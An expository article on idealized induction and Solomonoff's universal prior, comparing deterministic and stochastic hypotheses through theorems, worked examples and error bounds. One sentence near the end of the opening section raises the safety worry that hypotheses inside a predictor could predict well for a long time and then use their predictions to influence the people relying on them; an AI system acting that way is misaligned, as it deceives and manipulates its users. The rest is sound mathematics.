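# Deterministic and Stochastic Hypotheses in Idealized Induction

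## Predicting a sequence with many hypotheses

Idealized induction is the study of how a reasoner with unlimited memory and computing time should learn from data. In the standard model, a predictor receives a sequence one symbol at a time and, before each new symbol, assigns a probability to every symbol that could come next. It bases these probabilities on a set of weighted hypotheses about the source of the sequence, and it updates the weights as data come in. Researchers in statistics, philosophy and algorithmic information theory (the branch of mathematics that measures information by the length of computer programs) use the model as an ideal to compare real learning methods against. They have built it both from hypotheses that fix the whole sequence exactly and from hypotheses that only give probabilities, and there is disagreement about whether this choice matters.

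Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed giving each string of symbols a prior probability that depends on how long an input must be to make a universal Turing machine (an idealized all-purpose computer) print that string. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, credits Leonid Levin with making the idea mathematically precise in 1970 and 1971.

### Sequences, hypotheses and weights

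Most of the theory concerns sequences of two symbols, 0 and 1. Hutter (2005), in *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, gives the example of a forecaster who knows the weather on past days, recorded as 1 for rain and 0 for sun, and announces a probability of rain for tomorrow. Sequence prediction is a narrow picture of science, since scientists also look for general laws and often receive their data all at once. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, reply that other inductive problems, such as classification, can be restated as sequence prediction. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, accepts the objections but considers the setting general enough for foundational questions.

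Past data alone do not determine the next symbol. One of Sterkenburg's examples is the string 010011000, which consists of blocks of zeros, each followed by an equal block of ones. If the block length grows by one each time (1, 2, 3), the next symbol is 1, but if it doubles (1, 2, 4), the next symbol is 0. Both rules fit all nine symbols, so a predictor needs some basis other than the data for favouring one of them. A Bayesian predictor gives each hypothesis a positive prior weight before any data arrive, with the weights summing to at most 1.

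In this setting, a hypothesis must assign a probability to every finite string. "This coin lands heads 70% of the time" does so, but "This coin lands heads between 50% and 75% of the time" doesn't, because it covers many different coins. Rathmanner and Hutter contrast a fair coin, which has a one-half probability of landing heads whatever came before, with a deck of cards in a known order, where the next card has probability 1 and every other card has probability 0.

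The deck represents a deterministic hypothesis, which is a program that prints one exact sequence. Its first wrong symbol rules it out permanently. The coin represents a stochastic hypothesis, which is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next symbol. An unlikely symbol lowers the hypothesis's weight without ruling it out.

Mathematically, both fit one form. A measure μ assigns to each finite string x the probability μ(x) that the sequence starts with x. The empty string has probability 1, and the two ways of continuing a string share out its probability exactly:

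μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x)

The probability of the symbol a after the string x is then μ(xa) / μ(x). Under the fair coin, every string of length t has probability 2^(−t). Under a deterministic hypothesis, every initial piece of one particular sequence has probability 1 and every other string has probability 0. A deterministic hypothesis is therefore an extreme case of a measure. A predictor's hypothesis class is the set of hypotheses to which it gives any weight, and a class that contains all the stochastic programs also contains the deterministic ones. The disagreement is about whether to admit anything beyond the deterministic ones.

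A Bayesian mixture is a predictor that averages the predictions of all the hypotheses in its class by their current weights. Write w(h) for the prior weight of hypothesis h, and h(x) for the probability of the string x under h. The mixture gives x the probability

ξ(x) = Σ w(h) · h(x)

with the sum running over the whole class, and it gives the next symbol a the probability ξ(xa) / ξ(x). The current weight of a hypothesis comes from Bayes' rule:

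w(h | x) = w(h) · h(x) / ξ(x)

In practice, one can apply the rule one symbol at a time. After each symbol, one multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it assigned to that symbol, then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1.

### Three hypotheses and four symbols

Suppose the class contains only the all-zeros sequence, the alternating sequence 0101…, and the fair coin. Each starts with weight 1/3, and the data are 0, 1, 0, 0.

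| Symbols so far | All zeros | Alternating | Fair coin | Mixture's probability that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 5/6 |
| 0 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 9/10 |
| 010 | 0 | 8/9 | 1/9 | 1/18 |
| 0100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Both deterministic hypotheses assign probability 1 to the opening 0, while the coin assigns it only 1/2, so the coin's weight falls to half that of either deterministic hypothesis. The 1 that follows eliminates the all-zeros hypothesis, because Bayes' rule multiplies its weight by zero and no later data can restore it. The alternating hypothesis reaches a weight of 8/9 after the third symbol, but the fourth eliminates it too. The coin then has all the weight, although it assigned each of the four symbols a probability of only 1/2.

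If the fourth symbol had been 1, the alternating hypothesis would have had weight 16/17 and the coin 1/17. The coin's weight would keep shrinking if the alternation continued, but it would never reach zero.

The example also shows how much worse it is to predict with a mixture than with the right hypothesis from the start. The mixture gave the whole string 0100 a probability of 1/48, which is the coin's prior weight (1/3) times the coin's probability for the string (1/16). In general, ξ(x) is at least w(h) · h(x) for every h in the class, because the other terms of the sum can only add to it. Theorists call this property dominance. Sterkenburg uses it to derive a guarantee about log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to the symbol that occurred. On any sequence, however long, the total log loss of the mixture exceeds that of a hypothesis h in the class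 by no more than −log w(h), which is about 1.6 bits for the coin.

If the coin is removed from the class, every weight is zero after the fourth symbol. Applying Bayes' rule would then mean dividing by zero, so the predictor can't make a prediction. To avoid this, a class of only deterministic hypotheses must be large enough to contain, for any possible data, a program that prints exactly those data.

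### Programs, simplicity and the universal prior

Solomonoff's approach meets that demand by admitting every program. The programs run on a monotone machine, a Turing machine that reads its input tape in one direction and never changes output it has written. A universal monotone machine can imitate every other monotone machine. Its input begins with a code that describes the machine to imitate and continues with the input for that machine. The code has to mark its own end so that the universal machine can separate the description from what follows. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* explains one way to do this, which is to put the length of the description before it. Programs that mark their own end are called self-delimiting.

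We can then measure simplicity by program length. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that prints x and halts. A string of a million zeros has a very small K, because a few lines of code produce it. A record of a million coin tosses almost always needs a program about as long as the record. For a hypothesis h, K(h) is likewise the length of the shortest program that computes the probabilities of h. Rathmanner and Hutter recommend 2^(−K(h)) as the prior weight of h. Every computable hypothesis then has positive weight, and each additional bit of complexity halves it. Kraft's inequality, a theorem about self-delimiting codes, ensures that the weights sum to at most 1.

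This measure is objective only up to a constant. Switching to a different universal machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the same for all strings, and this becomes negligible over a long enough sequence. But Sterkenburg points out that for any given string, one can choose two machines whose values of K differ by as much as one likes.

The universal prior M is the probability that a universal monotone machine, fed with fair coin flips on its input tape, prints a string starting with x. As a formula:

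M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

Here ℓ(p) is the length of the program p, and the sum runs over all minimal programs whose output starts with x. A program is minimal if no shorter initial piece of it makes the machine print x.

Rathmanner and Hutter derive the powers of two by weighting all inputs equally, which turns out to strongly favor short programs. They suppose that some program of at most L bits governs the world, with nothing known about which, and give each of the 2^L strings of L bits the same weight, 2^(−L). A program of ℓ bits begins 2^(L−ℓ) of these strings, because the remaining bits can be anything without changing what it prints. Its total weight is therefore 2^(L−ℓ) · 2^(−L), or 2^(−ℓ). A ten-bit program gets 1/1024, and an eleven-bit program gets half of that.

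Some inputs send the machine into an endless loop in which it prints nothing more. Part of the probability of x then passes to neither x0 nor x1, so M is not a measure. It is a semimeasure, an assignment of probabilities to strings in which the continuations of a string may sum to less than the string itself:

M(x0) + M(x1) ≤ M(x)

Some authors read the missing part as the chance that the sequence ends. Sterkenburg doubts such readings and regards semimeasures mainly as a formal necessity. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, describe how to rescale M into a proper measure that predicts just as well. They also note that no program can compute M exactly, although one can approximate its values from below.

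The predicted probability that the symbol a follows x is M(xa) / M(x), as with any other mixture. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) states the matching form of dominance. If P(x) is the probability that the output of any given monotone machine T, fed with coin flips, starts with x, then M(x) is at least 2^(−c) · P(x), where c is the length of the code for T. M(x) is therefore smaller than P(x) by at most a factor of 2^c, which stays fixed however long the data grow.

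Each term in the sum for M belongs to a deterministic program. One can also build a universal predictor from stochastic hypotheses, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) does. This predictor mixes all semimeasures that a program can approximate from below, with weights of the form 2^(−K). The two constructions give the same mixture up to a constant factor.

### Selecting a single hypothesis

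A predictor may also pick one hypothesis and drop the rest. The best-known rule for this is minimum description length (MDL), which selects the hypothesis that gives the shortest code for the data. MDL relies on a correspondence between probabilities and code lengths, which Poland and Hutter (2004) set out in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*. An outcome of probability q gets a code word of about −log₂ q bits. Suppose the data are a thousand tosses of a bent coin, 700 of them heads.

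One-part MDL looks for the shortest program whose output starts with these thousand results, including the noise. The length of that program is the monotone complexity of the data, Km. The method then predicts the next symbol for which the extended string has the shortest program. Hutter shows that this procedure can fail when the data are noisy.

Two-part MDL looks for the stochastic hypothesis that minimizes the length of its own code plus the length of the data's code given that hypothesis. Here that hypothesis would probably be a short program for "heads with probability 0.7", and encoding the tosses would take about 881 more bits. The simplest version of the method uses that program alone to predict the next toss.

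A Bayesian mixture keeps every hypothesis that still has positive weight, including the coins with a bias of 0.69 or 0.71 and the long programs that happen to list all thousand tosses. Its prediction is the weighted average of their predictions.

### The question and three answers

People disagree about whether the hypothesis class of an idealized predictor should contain only deterministic programs or stochastic ones too. Some think the choice makes no difference, some prefer deterministic hypotheses, and others prefer stochastic ones. They do not always have the same predictor in mind. The predictor may average its hypotheses or select one, its programs may or may not have a limit on length or running time, and it may only observe the sequence or act on the world that produces it. The choice also comes up in safety research, where researchers worry that some programs in the class could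 predict well for a long time and then use their predictions to influence the people who rely on them.

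## The view that the choice makes no difference

Defenders of the first view argue that a predictor using only deterministic programs does just as well on noisy data as one using stochastic programs, even though deterministic hypotheses form a small part of the class of stochastic ones. For the universal prior M, they say, averaging over deterministic programs is equivalent to averaging over stochastic ones, because the weight spread across many deterministic programs can act as a probability. A theorem supports them, but their view depends on the theorem's conditions, which are easy to overlook.

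### A fair coin as a deterministic program

The fair coin looks like the hardest case. It seems impossible to replace it with a separate program for each infinite sequence of tosses, because there are infinitely many sequences and equal weights would all have to be zero.

The solution is to use the rest of the input tape. Suppose that on some universal monotone machine, the four bits 1011 mean "print whatever comes next on the tape". If the tape begins with 1011000, the machine prints 000 and keeps reading. This input has seven bits, so it adds 2^(−7) to M(000). For any string x of n symbols, the copying program adds 2^(−4) · 2^(−n) to M(x). A fair-coin hypothesis with a prior weight of 1/16 would add the same amount to a Bayesian mixture.

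Updating also has the same effect on the mixture in both versions. In the deterministic version, the input 1011000 can continue with a 0 or a 1, and each continuation carries half of the input's weight. If the next symbol in the data is 0, the tapes that continue with a 1 drop out, which removes half of the weight. In the stochastic version, Bayes' rule halves the weight of the coin hypothesis.

Nothing in this construction is random. The coin flips in the definition of M only describe how much weight each tape receives, and the predictor adds up the weights of all possible tapes without sampling any of them.

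### From the fair coin to any computable probability

A program that copies the tape can simulate only a fair coin. To simulate a coin that lands on 0 three-quarters of the time, a program treats the remaining bits on the tape as a binary fraction, so a tape that continues with 101 stands for some number between 5/8 and 3/4. The program divides the interval from 0 to 1 into slices, one for each possible output, with each slice's width equal to that output's probability. Once the bits it has read confine the number to one slice, it prints the corresponding symbols.

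| Output begins with | Slice | Shortest tape beginnings that lead to it | Their total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 to 9/16 | 0 and 1000 | 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16 |
| 01 | 9/16 to 12/16 | 1001 and 101 | 1/16 + 1/8 = 3/16 |
| 10 | 12/16 to 15/16 | 110 and 1110 | 1/8 + 1/16 = 3/16 |
| 11 | 15/16 to 1 | 1111 | 1/16 |

The weights in the last column are the biased coin's probabilities. The program continues by cutting each slice again in the ratio of three to one. The same method works for any measure μ whose values a program can compute to any desired precision. The program divides the slice for x into one part of width μ(x0) and another of width μ(x1). If a boundary has an endless binary expansion, as 1/3 does, the program would read the tape that points exactly at it forever without selecting a slice, but a single infinite tape has probability zero, so the output probabilities stay the same.

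Arithmetic coding, a method of data compression, uses the same scheme in reverse. In the online discussion *Solomonoff induction on a random string*, one participant uses it to explain how deterministic programs can handle rolls of a die. Each roll is recorded as "Off" if the die shows 1 and "On" otherwise. Arithmetic coding shortens such a record to about 65% of its length on average, so the shortest programs that reproduce it consist of a decoder followed by compressed data. These programs all reproduce the same record but differ in the bits that come after. Each makes one definite prediction, and about five-sixths of them, by weight, predict "On".

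### The general theorem

Both constructions are instances of a theorem that Sterkenburg traces to a 1970 paper by A. K. Zvonkin and Leonid Levin. The theorem states that monotone machines fed with coin flips produce all lower semicomputable semimeasures and no others. A semimeasure is lower semicomputable if a program can produce estimates that converge to its true values without ever decreasing.

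One direction has a short proof. For a monotone machine T, let λ_T(x) be the probability that its output starts with x when its input consists of coin flips. Every tape that leads to x0 or x1 also leads to x, and no tape leads to both x0 and x1, so λ_T is a semimeasure for the same reason as M. One can approximate λ_T(x) from below by running T on all finite inputs in parallel and adding the weight of each input found to produce x, without counting any tape twice.

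The other direction starts with a semimeasure and builds a machine for it. A comment under *Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg*, a discussion of the AI researcher's introductory text, describes the idea for a single random draw. The machine reads its input as a number y between 0 and 1 and keeps a running total of the probability that the rising estimates have assigned so far. When the total passes y, the machine prints the value whose estimate has just gone up. Suppose the estimates first give 0.2 to A, then 0.3 to B, then another 0.1 to A. The machine prints A if y is below 0.2 or between 0.5 and 0.6, and B if y is between 0.2 and 0.5. It therefore prints A with probability 0.3, matching A's total estimate. If the estimates never add anything more, the machine runs forever without printing anything when y is above 0.6.

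The commenter suggests repeating this draw for every symbol of the output. That is enough for a computable measure but not for every semimeasure, because the probability of the next symbol is a ratio of two estimates, and the ratio of two rising numbers can fall. Sterkenburg's *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability* (2015) gives a full construction that avoids this problem. Whenever the estimate for x0 rises, the machine assigns more tapes to x0, choosing them from tapes that already lead to x but not yet to x0 or x1. If too few are available, it assigns those and waits for the estimate for x to rise. The semimeasure inequality ensures that there are enough tapes in the end. Since the estimates never fall, the machine does not have to take back any symbol.

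The theorem's deterministic class includes programs that stop printing after a while, and its stochastic class includes semimeasures that lose probability along the way, though one might prefer to exclude both. Hutter (2011) explains in *Universal Learning Theory* that no algorithm can filter out the programs that stop, because doing so would solve the halting problem (the problem of deciding whether a program ever finishes). For similar reasons, no algorithm can list all the computable measures and nothing else. Levin addressed this by widening the stochastic class to semimeasures.

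Restricting the predictor to computable measures would not work either. Hutter (2005) shows in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* that no computable predictor can dominate all computable measures. For any computable predictor, a program can work out at each step which symbol the predictor gives a lower probability, and print that symbol. The resulting sequence is computable, yet the predictor gives each of its symbols a probability of about one-half at most. A universal predictor is therefore uncomputable whether its hypotheses are deterministic or stochastic.

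In his 2011 article, Hutter also gives an intuitive reason why the stochastic hypotheses add nothing, which is that they are "in the convex hull of the deterministic ones". The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages. For three points, it is the triangle between them. Each stochastic hypothesis is likewise a weighted average of deterministic ones, so a mixture of stochastic hypotheses is also a weighted average of deterministic ones.

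### What is identical and what is equal up to a constant

The theorem makes it possible to rewrite M as a stochastic mixture. Every input on which the universal machine prints anything begins with the code c_i of some monotone machine T_i. Sorting the sum for M by these codes gives

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(c_i)) · λ_{T_i}(x)

where ℓ(c_i) is the length of the code. The original sum ran over deterministic programs. This one is a Bayesian mixture of semimeasures with weights 2^(−ℓ(c_i)), and by the theorem it includes every lower semicomputable semimeasure.

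Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, prove that the match is exact in both directions. Earlier authors had shown only that each construction is at least a constant times the other. The rewriting above proves one direction by turning any M into a mixture. The proof of the other direction starts with a mixture that gives every lower semicomputable semimeasure a positive weight, with weights that can be approximated from below. It splits each weight into powers of two. A weight of 3/8, for instance, becomes 1/4 + 1/8, and the corresponding machine receives a two-bit code and a three-bit code. A theorem about self-delimiting codes guarantees that all the required codes can be assigned. One then builds a universal machine that runs T_i after reading any of the codes for T_i, and its M equals the mixture on every non-empty string. Sterkenburg later noticed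 that the machines used in the proof might not include every monotone machine, in which case the new machine might not be universal. He fixed this by putting a machine already known to be universal at a suitable place in the list.

The two families of priors are the same, since every M equals some mixture and every mixture equals the M of some machine. But if one fixes the machine in advance and gives each semimeasure ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)), the two predictors agree only up to a constant factor.

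A third family, larger than these two, contains every lower semicomputable semimeasure that dominates all the others, whether or not it is a mixture of them. Wood and colleagues give an example by changing a dominant semimeasure so that the first symbol is 0 or 1 with probability exactly 1/2 each. The result still dominates all the others, but it can't be the M of any machine. M always assigns some probability to the output ending at any given point, because for every program that prints at least n symbols, there is another that runs it, counts to n and stops. The altered semimeasure assigns no probability to the output ending before the first symbol.

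Even an exact match in predictions doesn't determine how probable each hypothesis is. In the comments to *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, the author considers three semimeasures, one of which is the equal average of the other two. Giving all three a weight of 1/3 produces the same mixture as leaving out the average and giving the other two 1/2 each. The predictions are identical, but the average has a probability of 1/3 in the first case and 0 in the second.

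The same gap between predictions and hypotheses puzzled the person who started the discussion *Solomonoff induction on a random string*. Given a terabyte of noise, the shortest deterministic program that fits the data will be about a terabyte long, and the questioner would have preferred a hypothesis of a few bytes that describes the data as random. A mixture of stochastic hypotheses does give high weight to such a short hypothesis. Other participants replied that both versions still assign the next bit a probability of about one-half. One said that the two are equivalent for someone who uses the predictions but not for someone who has to implement the predictor. The theorem guarantees equal forecasts but not equally useful explanations.

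Sterkenburg shows that the input tape can be filled by a heavily biased coin instead of a fair one, or by any other computable measure that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. As long as every machine's code keeps a positive probability, the set of all universal machines yields exactly the same family of priors as it does with fair coin flips. He concludes that some well-known philosophical arguments for M rest on an incidental feature of its definition. For example, Rathmanner and Hutter derive the powers of two from equal weights for all inputs, but a biased coin gives the same priors without weighting the inputs equally.

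### Convergence to the true probabilities

The equivalence matters most for data from a noisy source. Suppose that a computable measure μ generates the sequence. Because M is also a mixture that includes μ, dominance gives

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x)

up to a constant factor. Solomonoff used this inequality to prove in 1978 that the predictions of M converge to the true probabilities. The argument has three steps.

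First, leaving the constant aside, take the natural logarithm:

ln [μ(x) / M(x)] ≤ K(μ) · ln 2

The right-hand side stays the same however long x becomes. Next, write μ(x) and M(x) as products of the probabilities that they give to the successive symbols. The logarithm of the ratio then becomes a sum with one term for each prediction. On average over the sequences that μ generates, each term equals the relative entropy between the two predictions, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is never negative. Finally, for two symbols, the relative entropy is at least twice the squared difference between the probabilities that M and μ give to a 0. Adding up over all time steps gives

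Σ E[(M(0 | past) − μ(0 | past))²] ≤ ½ · ln 2 · K(μ) + constant

where E stands for the average over sequences drawn from μ.

If the shortest program for μ has 100 bits, the total is at most about 35, plus the constant. (The version in Hutter's *Universal Learning Theory* adds the squared errors for both symbols, so its bound is about 69.) The total is over infinitely many predictions, so the errors must shrink towards zero. The expected number of predictions that are off by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500, since each adds at least 0.01 to the total. The theorem doesn't limit when these errors happen, so they could come late.

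*Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (Gács 2021) illustrates the result with a sequence in which digits of π alternate with random digits. After enough data, M predicts the digits of π with probability close to 1 and gives each possible random digit a probability close to 0.1, without anyone having to specify which positions are random. A deterministic program for this sequence computes π for every other position and fills in the rest from its input tape.

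Wood and colleagues point out that the proof of convergence requires only dominance. It therefore applies to M, to every universal mixture and to the larger family that contains both. Someone who cares only about long-run predictive accuracy has no reason to prefer one construction to another.

### Where the equivalence stops

All of this depends on an input tape that never runs out, because the copying program can stand in for a fair coin only while new bits keep arriving. If each program must instead print one fixed sequence with no input beyond its own code, no weighting of the programs gives a mixture that matches the fair coin up to a constant factor.

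To see this, pick a finite number N of programs that together hold all but a thousandth of the total weight. These programs produce at most N of the 2^n strings of length n, and the remaining strings share the last thousandth of the weight. When n is large, some of them therefore receive no more than about a thousandth of the 2^(−n) that the coin gives them. The same argument works for a millionth or any smaller fraction, so no constant is small enough. M does not have this problem because the copying program gives every string of length n at least 2^(−4) · 2^(−n).

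Hutter's remark about the convex hull depends on what counts as a deterministic hypothesis. The fair coin is an average of deterministic sequences only if the average runs over all infinite tapes, and almost none of the resulting sequences has a finite program of its own. If a "deterministic hypothesis" is a finite program that determines the entire sequence by itself, then the fair coin is not in the hull.

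A mixture of self-contained programs still predicts fair coin tosses almost as well as the true probabilities do. For every string x of n bits, some program prints x followed by zeros, and Gács notes that K(x) is at most n + 2 log₂ n plus a constant. If a program of length ℓ has weight 2^(−ℓ), the mixture's total log loss on n tosses exceeds that of the true probabilities by at most about 2 log₂ n bits plus a constant. For a million tosses, 2 log₂ n is about 40 bits. The excess per toss goes to zero, but the total excess keeps growing on almost every sequence of tosses, whereas the total excess of M stays below a fixed limit.

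Requiring programs to halt changes the mathematics further. A machine whose programs are self-delimiting and halt after printing a string defines what Sterkenburg calls a discrete semimeasure. It gives each string the probability that the machine prints exactly that string, and these probabilities sum to at most 1 over strings of all lengths. Under M, the strings of each length can have a total probability close to 1. A discrete semimeasure and M can also order strings differently. A million zeros may be more probable than 837,411 zeros under a discrete semimeasure, since the number one million is easier to specify. Under M, the longer string can never be more probable than the shorter one, because every sequence that starts with a million zeros also starts with 837,411 of them.

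In his 2005 paper on computable priors, Hutter warns that M(x) and 2^(−K(x)) can lead to predictors of very different quality, even though they are roughly equal. Their rough equality, and the fact that K is defined in terms of halting programs, are therefore not enough reason to ignore this distinction. The proof of convergence requires that M be a semimeasure and that its logarithm split exactly into one term per symbol, and 2^(−K(x)) meets neither condition.

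The universal machine must also pass the rest of the tape on unchanged. One participant in *Solomonoff induction on a random string* tried to defeat the predictor with a wasteful encoding. If the first bit is 1, the machine copies the rest of the tape to the output. If it is 0, the machine runs an ordinary program but uses only every tenth bit. This was meant to favor the copying program by making the decoder for the biased die and its compressed data ten times longer. But another participant noticed that the ignored bits can take any values, so an ordinary program of ℓ bits now has 2^(9ℓ) versions. Each has a weight of 2^(−10ℓ), so their total weight is still 2^(−ℓ).

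The first participant then changed the rules so that the program fails unless all the ignored bits are zero, which leaves only one working version of each program. For n throws of the die, the compressed data now take up about 6.5n bits of tape instead of 0.65n, while copying takes only n bits. Because copying is shorter, the predictor stays near one-half when it should move to five-sixths. The discussion ended without a clear explanation, although the participant suspected that the encoding violated some condition of the theorem. The violated condition is in Wood and colleagues' definition of universality, which requires a universal machine that receives the code for T followed by an input to behave exactly as T does on that input. The penalty for simulating T is then the fixed length of its code, whereas in the altered encoding the penalty grows with the data.

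The first version of the wasteful encoding also shows why the predictor has to sum over all programs. The shortest program for the data became ten times longer, and the predictions stayed the same only because so many other programs contributed to the sum. A predictor that selects a single program doesn't have these contributions and can fail on noisy data. A limit on program length can also exclude the long inputs that the deterministic version needs to represent noise.

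Defenders of the equivalence usually ignore constants. A difference of 100 bits between two machines can change the weight of a hypothesis by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. This is tolerable for long-run prediction, because it adds about 35 to the bound on the total squared error and the predictions still converge. It is harder to dismiss when two hypotheses fit all the data so far but disagree about what comes next, because their relative weight then decides the prediction. Arguments about whether simulated worlds could come to dominate a universal predictor depend on such comparisons.

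## The view that hypotheses should be deterministic

Some people prefer deterministic hypotheses because they think chance is only ignorance of causes. A coin lands heads because of how someone threw it, and a person who knew every detail of the throw would not need probabilities. *Randomness*, a text on quantum physics, attributes this attitude to classical physics and contrasts it with the "true" randomness of quantum measurements, although committed determinists apply the attitude to those measurements too.

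A Bayesian mixture can contain probabilities both in the weights of the hypotheses and in the hypotheses themselves. If a probability only describes what a predictor does not know, the weights are enough, and a stochastic hypothesis would describe the predictor's ignorance as a feature of the world.

### Two deterministic accounts of noise

A deterministic program still has to produce data that look noisy. It can read the noise from its input tape, as the copying program does, so that the next noisy symbol depends on a part of the tape it has not yet read. Or it can compute the noise with a pseudorandom generator, a short algorithm that expands a starting number, called the seed, into a long sequence with no obvious pattern. In online discussions, people often use the generator to explain how a deterministic predictor could cope with a stochastic world. They treat that world as a hidden-variable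 world, in which quantities that nobody can observe fix every outcome, and the unknown seed is the hidden variable.

These accounts lead to different predictions. Suppose the noise comes from a known generator with a 256-bit seed. Each noisy symbol rules out about half of the remaining seeds, so after roughly 256 symbols only the right one is left, and the predictor can forecast all later noise exactly. Cryptographers rely on real computers being too slow to test so many seeds, but an idealized predictor has unlimited time. The input-tape account gives the same forecasts as a fair coin, while the generator account is a claim about the world that could be false.

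### Schmidhuber's computable universes

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber makes that claim about the whole universe. In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (1997), he imagines a "Great Programmer" whose computer runs every computable universe. Each universe advances in discrete steps, and a finite number of bits describes its state at each step. In this picture, noise is information that the physical laws leave out. Quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for the next state, so a program for our history has to specify which state occurred, using few bits for a probable state and many for an unlikely one.

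Schmidhuber suggests that these extra bits might be unnecessary, because a very short algorithm could be computing the positions of electrons light-years apart in a way that looks like noise. Physicists could easily miss such an algorithm, because no algorithm can find the shortest program for arbitrary data, and observers inside the universe can't measure its exact state.

In the later *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber turns this possibility into a prediction. Suppose an algorithm computes each state of the universe from the previous state and some noise. If a pseudorandom generator supplies the noise, the whole history has a short description. If the noise is truly random, a program for that history has to contain all the noise, and a million random bits reduce the program's weight by a factor of 2^1,000,000. Any particular history with true noise is therefore far less probable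 than one whose noise comes from a short algorithm.

This is correct for each noisy history individually, but there are 2^1,000,000 ways to fill in a million bits. Together, these histories have as much weight as the physical laws combined with the copying program. Schmidhuber acknowledges the problem for one prior based on program length, under which the most complex universes have a positive total probability. The prediction instead relies on a speed prior, which also gives less weight to slow programs and none to endless true randomness. A preference for short programs is therefore not enough, and the argument also needs an assumption about how much computation the world requires. Schmidhuber told the website Serious Science that this position is "more radical and stronger" than Solomonoff's, which assumes only that the probabilities are computable.

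The 1997 paper also argues that running all universes takes less information than running one. The program that runs them all is very short and needs no source of randomness, since it produces every possible pattern of noise. This doesn't help a predictor, because a predictor has to forecast one particular history, and picking that history out of the collection takes about as many bits as its noise contains.

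If Schmidhuber is right, events that physicists regard as random should be compressible. For example, a short and fast algorithm should compute when a neutron decays, and it might also link that decay to the decay of distant neutrons. Schmidhuber thinks evidence may be lacking only because nobody has searched systematically. Finding such an algorithm would strongly support his view. Failing to find one would prove little, because the output of a short program can look random, as the second billion binary digits of π do, and there is no known limit on how long a search might take.

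Experiments have not settled whether the world is deterministic. Calude, Dinneen and colleagues (2010), in *Experimental Evidence of Quantum Randomness Incomputability*, report evidence that no algorithm can reproduce quantum randomness exactly. But such evidence can't be conclusive, because incomputability is a property of infinite sequences, and for any finite record there is a program that reproduces it. Showing that the world is random is just as hard. Barrett and Huttegger, in *Quantum Randomness and Underdetermination*, argue that even an ideal observer may never have any evidence that quantum results are random. Svozil (2011), in *Indeterminism and Randomness Through Physics*, thinks the case for physical randomness rests on convention, subjective belief and preliminary evidence.

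Wolfram Science's *Physical randomness generators* adds that detailed analysis of physical devices has almost always found substantial deviations from perfect randomness. This only weakly supports determinism, because a program would still have to account for the randomness that remains. If a device produces ones 51% of the time, for example, exploiting that bias alone would compress its output by only about 0.03%.

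### A limit on the number of mistakes

Deterministic hypotheses are also mathematically attractive because a predictor can learn from them with a limited number of mistakes. This holds if one program in the class prints the predictor's data exactly, even if the universe as a whole is not deterministic.

To predict whether the next symbol will be 0 or 1, the predictor adds up the weights of the programs that print 0 next, does the same for 1, and names the symbol with the larger total. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) derives this weighted majority vote as a way to minimize the expected number of errors. After seeing the actual symbol, the predictor eliminates every program that did not print it.

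The proof of the limit is short:

1. The weights sum to at most 1 at the start.
2. Whenever the predictor makes a mistake, the programs that printed the correct symbol hold at most half of the remaining weight. Only they survive, so after m mistakes the remaining weight is at most 2^(−m). (Here the weights are not rescaled after each symbol.)
3. The true program h is never wrong, so its weight w(h) always remains.
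4. Therefore w(h) ≤ 2^(−m), which means that m ≤ log₂(1/w(h)).

If the true program has a weight of 2^(−500), the predictor makes at most 500 mistakes, however long the sequence. In the pseudorandom example, if the generator is also unknown and its code takes 1,000 bits, the code and the 256-bit seed together limit the predictor to 1,256 mistakes. The mistakes can come at any time, but each one reduces the number that can still occur. Some proposals for safe prediction rely on this property of elimination.

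With a finite class of equally weighted hypotheses, the same method is called the halving algorithm. *Algorithms and Improved bounds for online learning under finite hypothesis class* (2019) gives the maximum number of mistakes as log₂ of the number of hypotheses, so with eight hypotheses the algorithm makes at most three mistakes.

The limit would not be this small without voting. Sterkenburg describes a simpler method that lists the hypotheses and always predicts with the first one that still fits the data. This method also stops making mistakes eventually, but it can make one for every wrong hypothesis listed before the true one. If the list is ordered by length, a 500-bit program could have around 2^500 others ahead of it.

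The universal prior has a similar guarantee. Rathmanner and Hutter show that if a deterministic program generates the data, the total prediction error is at most K · ln 2, where K is the complexity of the sequence. If K is 500 bits, this limit is about 347. The error on each symbol is 1 − q, where q is the probability the predictor gave to the symbol that occurred. This error is never more than −ln q, and dominance limits the sum of the −ln q terms to K · ln 2.

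Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, shows how the guarantee changes when the source is noisy. He considers predictors that choose each symbol at random according to their probabilities. Let E be the expected number of errors made by a predictor that knows the true probabilities. The universal predictor's expected number of errors exceeds E by less than

H + √(2·E·H)

where H is at most K · ln 2 plus a constant, and K is now the complexity of the true probabilities. For a deterministic source, E is zero and only H remains. If E is 100,000 and the true probabilities take 500 bits to describe, the limit on the excess rises to about 8,700, ignoring the constant. The average excess per prediction still goes to zero, but the formula no longer gives a fixed limit on the total.

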